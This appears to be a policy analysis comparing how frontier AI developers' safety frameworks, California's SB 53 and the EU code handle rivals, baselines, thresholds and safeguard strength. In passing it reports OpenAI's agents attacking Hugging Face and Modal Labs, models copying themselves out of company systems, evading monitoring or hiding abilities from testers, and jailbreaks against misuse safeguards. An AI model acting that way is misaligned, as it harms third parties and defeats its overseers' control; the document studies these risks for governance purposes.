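Google also considers rivals when it decides how well to protect model weights, and here the rule covers AI research too. Google may accept less than its recommended security level if its protection matches or exceeds that of models with similar capabilities or risks, though a model can meet this standard and still be poorly protected if its rivals are. Google may also adjust the recommendation itself if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model because he could get similar capabilities more easily elsewhere.

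OpenAI sets stricter terms. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
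- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Suppose four companies' safeguards score 90, 80, 70 and 40 out of 100, and the first three all follow OpenAI's rule. They can't keep undercutting one another, but each could end up at 41. How low they can go depends on the least careful developer, so if its score fell to 20, the others could fall to 21. The condition would also require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again if the rival improved.

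OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting any of these conditions. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to judge a safeguard sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering a requirement or announcing anything.

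Meta compares each new model with a reference class of similar models. These comparisons have counted for less in a model's favor since the 2026 revision of its framework, under which the main test is whether the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's plans can also become stricter in response to its rivals' conduct. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic describes three situations and promises something different in each. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

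| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
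| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has since met that threshold, but the promise that applies when it is in the lead probably has little effect now. In September Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development "across the industry", so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor is close.

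The promise that depends on competitors being careful applies only if all of them are. If Anthropic had five close competitors and each had an independent 80 percent chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance of all five making one would be about 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, but companies disclose little about their unreleased models.

Neither promise to delay applies when at least one careless competitor is close behind, although the overall danger may be greatest then. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but does not promise to.

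Anthropic does have to declare when it uses its rivals' behaviour to justify its own. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because of such an argument, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how much the comparison mattered. The report must also describe any benefits of going ahead and the steps Anthropic took to warn the public and encourage regulation.

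Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, must both approve the report. This makes it harder for two executives to excuse a risk under commercial pressure, though the company still decides what counts as "major". The word "unavoidably" may also be too strong, because a law or an agreement might prevent some of the risk that rivals pose.

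OpenAI's rule is stronger in one respect, since it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. Anthropic has no such general rule, but for known chemical and biological weapons it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, whatever its rivals do.

### Which world to compare with

Companies often use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide whether to release it.

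| Company | Baseline for judging the danger | How rivals' models affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A world without generative AI, for misuse levels | Weaker safeguards on similar public models count in favour of release |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for novices seeking weapons | Other companies' deployments count in every judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | Anthropic must report the absolute risk, and must disclose more if it relies on marginal risk |
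| Meta | A world without general-purpose AI, for choosing which risks to track | Existing models may be available to the comparison group in a study of uplift |

The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a certain weapon without generative AI, 5 percent with the best public chatbot and 6 percent with Google's new model. The new model makes success six times as likely as it would be without generative AI, but adds one percentage point to the chance with the best public chatbot. Google could consistently conclude that the model has reached a critical level and that releasing it would change little.

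Under the second comparison, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so risk can keep growing even if every company stays within the limit. If a rule lets each new model add up to 10 percent to the risk left by the last, seven releases could raise the risk to 1.1⁷, or 1.95, times its starting level. Four companies that each release a model every three months would reach seven releases in a little over five months.

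A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If the total risk may never exceed the starting level by more than 10 percent, one release that raises it by 10 percent uses up the allowance, and a second would break the limit by bringing the total to 21 percent above the starting level. In its first condition, OpenAI promises not to increase the overall risk "meaningfully", but it doesn't say whether it would add up several small increases or judge each one separately.

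Fixed baselines also become outdated. If anyone can download a model that gives a novice a 5 percent chance of success, a baseline of 1 percent no longer describes the current risk. A company that compares its model only with what was available in 2021 might impose strict filters on biologists to withhold help that attackers already have. A company can avoid both problems by reporting the total increase in risk since a fixed year and the part its new model would add. Anthropic comes closest to this, since it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small.

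### Does one company's restraint make a difference?

The case for considering marginal risk begins with OpenAI's claim that a rival's careless release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. If that is right, a company that keeps its old standard imposes the same refusals and delays on legitimate users but prevents less harm, because some attackers switch to the rival's model. The company may also lose customers to that rival.

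How much protection remains depends on how attackers choose a model. Suppose the chances of getting dangerous help from three public models are 2, 2 and 20 percent. One of the companies at 2 percent then relaxes its safeguards until its model is also at 20 percent.

| What the attacker does | Chance of getting help before | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the weakest model | 20% | 20% |
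| Uses any one of the three at random | 8% | 14% |
| Tries all three, with independent chances | 23% | 37% |

The numbers are invented, but a company would have to know the real ones before it could call its marginal risk low. Its restraint makes a difference unless attackers go straight to the model with the weakest safeguards and stop there. A determined attacker would probably try several models, and a careless one might use the chatbot he already pays for. Google and OpenAI don't publish estimates of how attackers choose models. They could look for evidence, for example by studying whether people they ban for misuse turn up on other services.

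Marginal reasoning can also undercount harm when several companies use it at once. Suppose either of two models alone would cause 100 deaths a year, and both together would cause 110. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would save only 10 lives a year. These marginal contributions add up to 20 deaths, so neither company counts the other 90. If the companies split the total equally, each would be responsible for 55.

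In this way, every company can act reasonably by its own rule while nobody takes responsibility for the total. A company can reply that it controls only its own model, and that accepting responsibility for 55 deaths doesn't enable it to prevent more than 10. That is a fair reply to a demand that it unilaterally withdraw its model, but a less convincing reason not to disclose the total or not to seek an agreement under which both companies would withdraw their models.

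A lab that compares its model with today's market can also mistake a temporary problem for a permanent one. A rival can fix a weak filter on an online service within weeks, but nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Google's security rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. If Google relaxed its security because of a rival's poorly protected online model and a thief then published Google's weights, those weights would stay public even after the rival improved its safeguards.

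Restraint may also influence other companies. If one developer keeps its safeguards, customers and legislators can point to it when a rival claims that such safeguards are impractical. A developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's removes that example as well as the protection. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on this influence, and a calculation that treats rivals' conduct as fixed leaves it out. Nobody has measured the size of the effect, so relying on it alone would be risky.

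I think this makes marginal risk a legitimate consideration when a dangerous ability is already permanently available, but a much weaker excuse when a rival could still improve its safeguards.

### Attempts to change what rivals do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A promise to slow down if others do is not credible, because each company would gain by breaking it. The companies would need penalties for breaking the promise.

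Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors rests on the more hopeful assumption that a company would prefer to be careful as long as its rivals were too. If so, good evidence about rivals could be enough to keep companies careful, and outside inspections might make fines unnecessary. Companies' statements can't settle whether the assumption is right, since a company that intended to break an agreement would also say it wanted one.

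#### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

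The statement doesn't bind anyone. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked for ways to coordinate later and did not call for a slower pace now. If the government agreed, it would have to support work on coordination tools, but no company would have to change a threshold or delay a model. But the request addresses a gap, because an agreement to slow down does little good if nobody can tell whether a rival is complying.

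#### From shared standards to shared limits

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. In a separate policy post, OpenAI argued for "shared safety bars" that determine when development should slow or stop, and for mandatory American rules based on what models can do. Common measurements would make it easier to check claims about rivals, including the claim OpenAI must confirm before it relaxes its own requirements.

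On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help companies trust one another's claims, but an audit of internal controls doesn't determine how dangerous a model may become before its developer must stop.

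OpenAI took up that question in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It proposed two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

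OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. The limit would then depend on something outside the model, which is how much human overseers can still understand and control. But OpenAI doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check, so the proposal doesn't yet oblige any company, including OpenAI, to stop at a particular point. If developers adopted it and filled in those details, each would have to show that its safeguards worked before continuing past a threshold.

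In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point about the wording, since OpenAI would let the limits rise as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. But a limit that moves only after a developer passes a demanding test is still a limit. OpenAI has yet to settle the important questions of who sets the test and who may decide that a developer has passed.

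#### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

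perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might give each one a probability of one in five, for a perplexity of 5. Developers usually calculate perplexity over tokens, which can be parts of words.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives a continuous score, so it could show gradual progress that a pass-or-fail test misses. But for their scores to be comparable, rival companies would have to use the same text, count its units in the same way and keep it out of their training data. The score also doesn't compare a model with people, although OpenAI wants limits relative to people. Someone would still have to work out which score corresponds to a model that humans can no longer monitor.

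Perplexity is also only distantly related to what an attacker could do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and two models with the same perplexity may refuse very different requests. A threshold based on perplexity alone would be inside-out, since it would start from something every company can measure. OpenAI proposes to use the score alongside other tests, which answers part of this objection. It has also decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time, which a company can do without waiting for its rivals.

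#### Limiting speed instead

Amodei published his own proposals on the same day as OpenAI's. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, sees the main difference as whether to limit how fast AI advances or how much smarter than people it becomes. In September, Amodei had already called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

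Of these speed limits, only Anthropic's own 14-day wait is in effect. Amodei wants a law to require a wait from every frontier developer, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone. Reece thinks even 14 days would prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately improves the next. Häggström disagrees. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 360 to 540 days. These totals overstate the delay if researchers can make progress with older models during the waits.

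A speed limit is easier to specify than a limit on intelligence because it can be measured in days, but it is less closely tied to the danger. A fixed waiting period delays harmless models unnecessarily and may be too short for a model that has learned to hide its abilities from the people studying it.

#### How an agreement would change the frameworks

Shared rules would change how the companies' existing clauses apply, even before any law enforced those rules. If every close competitor could show that it had catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic's promise to match them would take effect, and it would have to delay its own models until it matched them. Google and OpenAI would also lose their grounds for relaxing safeguards, because no comparable model would have weaker ones.

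One developer outside the agreement could undo much of this. If a company in another country released a comparable model without safeguards, Google could again count that as a reason to release its own, and OpenAI could lower its requirements if its three conditions were met. Anthropic would no longer have to match the careful majority, because its promise depends on all competitors. An agreement among American companies would hold up better if the members also agreed in advance how far they may lower their standards in response to an outsider's model.

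## What the law and outside reviewers ask of a framework

California and the European Union both now regulate how large developers write their safety frameworks, but neither has set a level of danger at which every developer must stop. California mainly requires a company to publish its method and follow it. The EU's code of practice also prescribes much of the method, and most of the steps it prescribes start from threats outside the company.

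### California defines the catastrophe but not the threshold

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, begins with a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

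- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition starts from harm in the world, but it omits some harms that the companies' own frameworks cover. It probably excludes a gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because people supervise the model. It also omits a million separate scams that cost $2,000 each if, as is probable, their $2 billion of damage doesn't count as a single incident.

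The Act also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answers add no risk. This prevents each company's release from becoming part of the baseline for judging the next.

The duty to publish a framework applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These thresholds are based on what a state can check. California's Department of Technology will review them each year from 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Using checkable thresholds is sensible for a legal rule, though a smaller company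 could still train a dangerous model.

A company must describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. It chooses the thresholds itself. The company in the earlier example, which took its danger threshold of 60 percent from the experts' score on its benchmark, could probably comply by describing what it did.

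A company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. But a company must also publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Outsiders will therefore have more evidence when they compare versions of a framework, though they still won't have early drafts like those that let GAO trace how the nuclear threat changed.

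SB 53 is weakest on theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, however dangerous the model is.

### The EU code puts threats before tests

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can show they meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

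| Step | What a signatory must do | Who settles the content |
|---|---|---|
| Find the risks | Assess four listed risks and look for others to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society | The code sets a minimum, and outside evidence can add to it |
| Build scenarios | Work out how each risk could lead to harm | The company chooses the number and the detail |
| Gather evidence | Use sources such as past incidents, forecasts, experts and studies of other models, and design tests accordingly | Mostly the outside world |
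| Test the model | Draw out its abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could | The attackers |
| Set tiers | Define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached | The company |
| Decide | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | The company, which must justify its criteria |
| Secure the model | Name the attackers that its security should stop | The code sets a minimum, and the company adds any others it expects |

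The four listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory cannot drop a listed risk for lack of a good test, as OpenAI can under its Preparedness Framework. The code fixes the list first and also requires measurable tiers, so a signatory has to find a way to measure each listed risk.

The company still decides how high to set its tiers. If its model scores 40 on some test, it could set the next tier at 45 and satisfy the rule requiring a tier the model has not reached. It would also have to justify how that tier keeps the risk acceptable, and give an unredacted copy of its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the office questioned a tier with no link to harm, the company would find it hard to defend.

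The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice developers accept. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its rivals use it too. But these companies do much of the relevant research, so they also influence what counts as the state of the art.

#### An attacker with a budget

The code's security requirements come close to a design basis threat. Every signatory must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. They closely resemble the crime syndicates that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. A company must add foreign states only if it expects them to attack, because the code does not list them separately.

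Signatories must also plan for insiders, including senior managers, disgruntled employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Anthropic signed the code, but two months before the code was published, the company had excluded many human insiders from the threats its own ASL-3 standard covers. The code and the standard may be compatible in practice, because the code's specific measures against insiders, such as background checks and training, might not stop a determined executive.

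A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is a better use of marginal risk than Google's allowance for rivals with poor security, because a downloadable model stays available permanently.

The code lets a developer skip some steps, including outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either predate the code or have passed a full assessment, so a developer cannot build a chain of lightly tested models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, which usually rules out using a competitor's model.

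The code partly specifies which outside events should force a revision. Signatories must reassess their frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to think them inadequate, such as serious incidents or near misses involving "similar models". An accident at one company can therefore require another to review its framework, though not to change a particular threshold. Signatories must also report serious security breaches involving their models, including theft of the weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

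### What applies now

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). AEI still counted SB 53 as enacted law in October, but Congress could override it. A draft bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

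The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

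The code is voluntary, unlike the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they must show in some other way that they comply with any duties the Act gives them. Meta's grounds for reviewing its framework early still closely match the code's, which suggests that the code influences companies that have not signed it.

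### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI met these requirements by writing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document's higher tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, but the two frameworks differ in other ways.

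| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Listed as a systemic risk, but without published tiers |
| Loss of control | Levels only for AI self-improvement | Three tiers for autonomy, deception and evading oversight, mostly "exploratory" |
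| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the lower tier, without levels | Listed with biological and chemical weapons, but no tier describes them |

OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and SB 53 does not cover manipulation as such. Manipulation returned because the EU code counts damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, even if no one dies, so OpenAI may not have changed its assessment of the danger.

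OpenAI put manipulation back on its list because of the law, but it has not published a threshold for it, although the code requires tiers for all four listed risks. It may have defined tiers in the full version that the AI Office receives, though it says publicly that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model in use often works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. That is plausible, since a campaign's success depends partly on fake accounts and an audience that no test includes. Google, however, has found a way to test manipulation on volunteers.

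The rules had more effect on loss of control, where they led OpenAI to define tiers for a danger that its own criteria had left without any. The new document describes, for example, a model that can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test, including monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI published these tiers two months before its models attacked Hugging Face's systems, but they didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI applies the document mainly to models it has already deployed externally, and only in some cases to internal ones.

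OpenAI's summary of the harm threshold mentions "50 fatalities", while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The difference may not matter, because OpenAI presents the figure as one example of severe harm. The larger gap is in the security section, which covers encryption, access controls and staff screening but doesn't name a class of outside attacker, even though the code requires this. The AI Office should receive that information in OpenAI's reports on individual models, but the public cannot check it.

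Anthropic also keeps its own definition of catastrophic risk separate from the statutory one. An autonomous cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under California law, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Readers therefore need a company's legal documents as well as its better-known framework to know what it must do.

### Scoring the frameworks

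METR, an outside reviewer, checks each of the twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development, and quotes the relevant passages. By METR's count, nine of the twelve have capability thresholds and eleven cover the security of weights. Only seven include a plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Without such a plan, tests may not show that a model has reached a threshold. Six companies' policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

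METR's count shows whether an element is present but not how good it is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues tried to measure quality by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices from the twelve would still score only 52 percent.

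Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally fail to set quantitative risk tolerances, which are numerical limits on the harm they will accept. A company might state, for example, that its model may add no more than one chance in 100,000 a year of an attack that kills a thousand people. It could then derive its thresholds from that limit, as in Anterola and colleagues' method. Without such a limit, a company can describe a threat in detail but cannot derive a threshold from it. It also cannot show that a safeguard is strong enough, because it has not said how much risk may remain.

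Frameworks also commonly lacked systematic searches for unknown risks and clear thresholds for pausing development. The lack of searches matters for planning that starts from outside threats, because a company that considers only familiar dangers will not notice a new kind of attacker. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look beyond its four listed risks and to include open-ended testing.

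The scores have limits. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have decades of failure data, so criteria borrowed from them may require numbers that AI companies cannot yet justify. The researchers also scored the 2025 frameworks, before Meta, Google and Anthropic revised theirs. And a company can raise its score by writing a better document without changing what it does. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index partly corrects for this because its reviewers also judge conduct, which led them to distrust stated commitments. But its grades cover much more than frameworks, so a low grade doesn't show that a company's thresholds have a weak basis.

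### Other developers

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison shows how four other large companies differ from the main cases.

| Company | Dangers covered | How it describes its thresholds | Elements METR did not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Abilities that could cause severe harm to public safety | Conditions for halting development |
| Microsoft | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four qualitative levels, from low to critical | None |
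| NVIDIA | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | No capability thresholds; risk depends on abilities, intended use and autonomy | Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation of abilities, schedule of tests |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Numerical thresholds and metrics | Conditions for halting development, full elicitation of abilities, schedule of tests |

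Microsoft's weapons levels come closest to starting from outside threats, because they combine the attacker's skill with the difficulty of the weapon. A model is at the high level if it gives meaningful help to a person with a general scientific education who wants a known weapon, or to an expert who wants a new one. It is at the critical level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person seeking a known weapon. Microsoft prefers descriptions to scores because they are more flexible while risk assessment is still developing. This reason is based on the state of its tools, but the levels describe people outside the company.

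xAI takes nearly the opposite approach. It outlines numerical thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", so readers get a clearer number but a weaker commitment. A score is useful only if xAI can explain what an attacker could do with a model that exceeds it. The Future of Life Institute has credited xAI with a new or fuller framework, so some of the gaps METR found may have closed.

NVIDIA starts partly from its own products, considering what a model is for and how independently it will work. This helps a company decide how much care an ordinary product needs, but it is less useful against misuse because an attacker can ignore the intended use.

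In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning, and analyses each danger by the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. The first two factors lie outside the model, so on paper the method is closer than xAI's to starting from outside threats. But the framework does not bind the Chinese companies that build the most widely used models, and several large Chinese developers have not published frameworks of their own.

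## Deriving one safeguard from the outside in: a worked example and its objections

A company that has set a numerical limit on the harm it will accept can work out how strong a safeguard has to be. The example below concerns people who might use a chatbot to help plan a mass-casualty attack. All the figures in the example are invented.

### The calculation

Suppose 200 groups attempt such an attack each year, and half of them would use one company's model if it had no safeguards. A group has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model and a 1 percent chance with it, so the model adds 0.9 percentage points. Each success kills 10,000 people. In an average year the model therefore adds

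200 × 0.5 × 0.009 × 10,000 = 9,000 deaths

This is Anterola and colleagues' formula with one more input, the share of attackers who would use this particular model. The number of attacks would vary widely from year to year. With an average of 0.9 extra successful attacks a year, about four years in ten would have none, and some would have two or three.

Now suppose that 90 added deaths a year is the most that society will tolerate. Safeguards must then prevent 8,910 of the 9,000 deaths, or 99 percent. In general,

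share to remove = 1 − (harm tolerated ÷ harm added without safeguards)

The calculation so far doesn't depend on what the company can build. Suppose its engineers can remove 90 percent of the harm. If the company starts from that figure, it will install the 90 percent safeguard and can truthfully call it effective, since it prevents 8,100 deaths a year. The remaining 900 deaths are ten times the limit, but the company doesn't know that because it never estimated the 9,000 deaths that would occur without the safeguard.

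### What the company does about the gap

A company that starts from the threat has the same engineers and the same 90 percent safeguard, but it knows that the safeguard falls short and can publish the gap. It can also aim its research better. Raising the safeguard from 90 to 95 percent would still leave 450 deaths a year. To reach the limit, the company needs something that stops nine in ten of the attackers who get past the existing safeguard. A second safeguard could do this if the same trick doesn't defeat both.

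In the meantime, the company can delay the release or limit who gets the model. If checks on users' identities and purposes cut the share of groups that can get the model from 50 percent to 5 percent, the added harm before other safeguards falls to 900 deaths, and the existing safeguard reduces that to 90. People outside the company can also reduce the harm. If better emergency medicine halved the deaths from each attack, safeguards would have to remove only 98 percent of the harm.

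### Turning 99 percent into a test

Refusing 99 percent of dangerous requests may not remove 99 percent of the harm, because an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose instead measuring how long an attacker needs to get answers. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and records how long this takes. It then adds that time to the time the rest of an attacker's project would take. Some attackers will give up before they finish.

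In simplified notation, the expected harm in a year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this once for a world without its model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

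As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs three months with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add nine. If only one in a hundred attackers willing to spend three months would also spend a year, the safeguards remove about 99 percent of the added harm. If one in ten would, the same safeguards remove about 90 percent. So even the strength of a safeguard depends partly on who the attackers are.

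Clymer and colleagues divide the work of estimating these inputs. Threat specialists estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI. The developer's own tests help show what the unprotected model adds and how long the safeguards delay people.

In their scheme, a developer does not release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for ways around the safeguards, and if the risk is rising towards the limit, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. In a simulation with illustrative inputs, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough, though it would be too slow for an attack that needed only a few days of help from the model.

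### If only 20 groups try

The required strength changes a great deal with the number of groups.

| Groups a year | Deaths added without safeguards | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | None |
| 20 | 900 | 90% |
| 200 | 9,000 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 90,000 | 99.9% |

With 20 groups, the company's 90 percent safeguard is enough, so the company has no gap to publish and can release the model. It might do more good by spending its research money on another danger. With 200 groups, the same release would exceed the limit tenfold. A tenfold error in any other input would matter as much, because the formula multiplies its inputs, but an error that large is especially likely in the number of groups.

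If a company considers 20 and 200 groups equally likely, the average is 110 groups and 4,950 added deaths, so safeguards must remove about 98.2 percent. That is well above the midpoint between the 90 percent needed for 20 groups and the 99 percent needed for 200, because most of the expected deaths come from the 200-group case.

### Where real figures would come from

#### How many people try

AI companies see some attempts directly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. According to the news report carried by WDBO, Anthropic called its cases the "most notable and novel" and said they were not typical. Anthropic's report shows that attempts happen and gives defenders useful examples of methods, but it doesn't provide a yearly rate. It also can't include people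 whom Anthropic failed to notice or who used another company's model.

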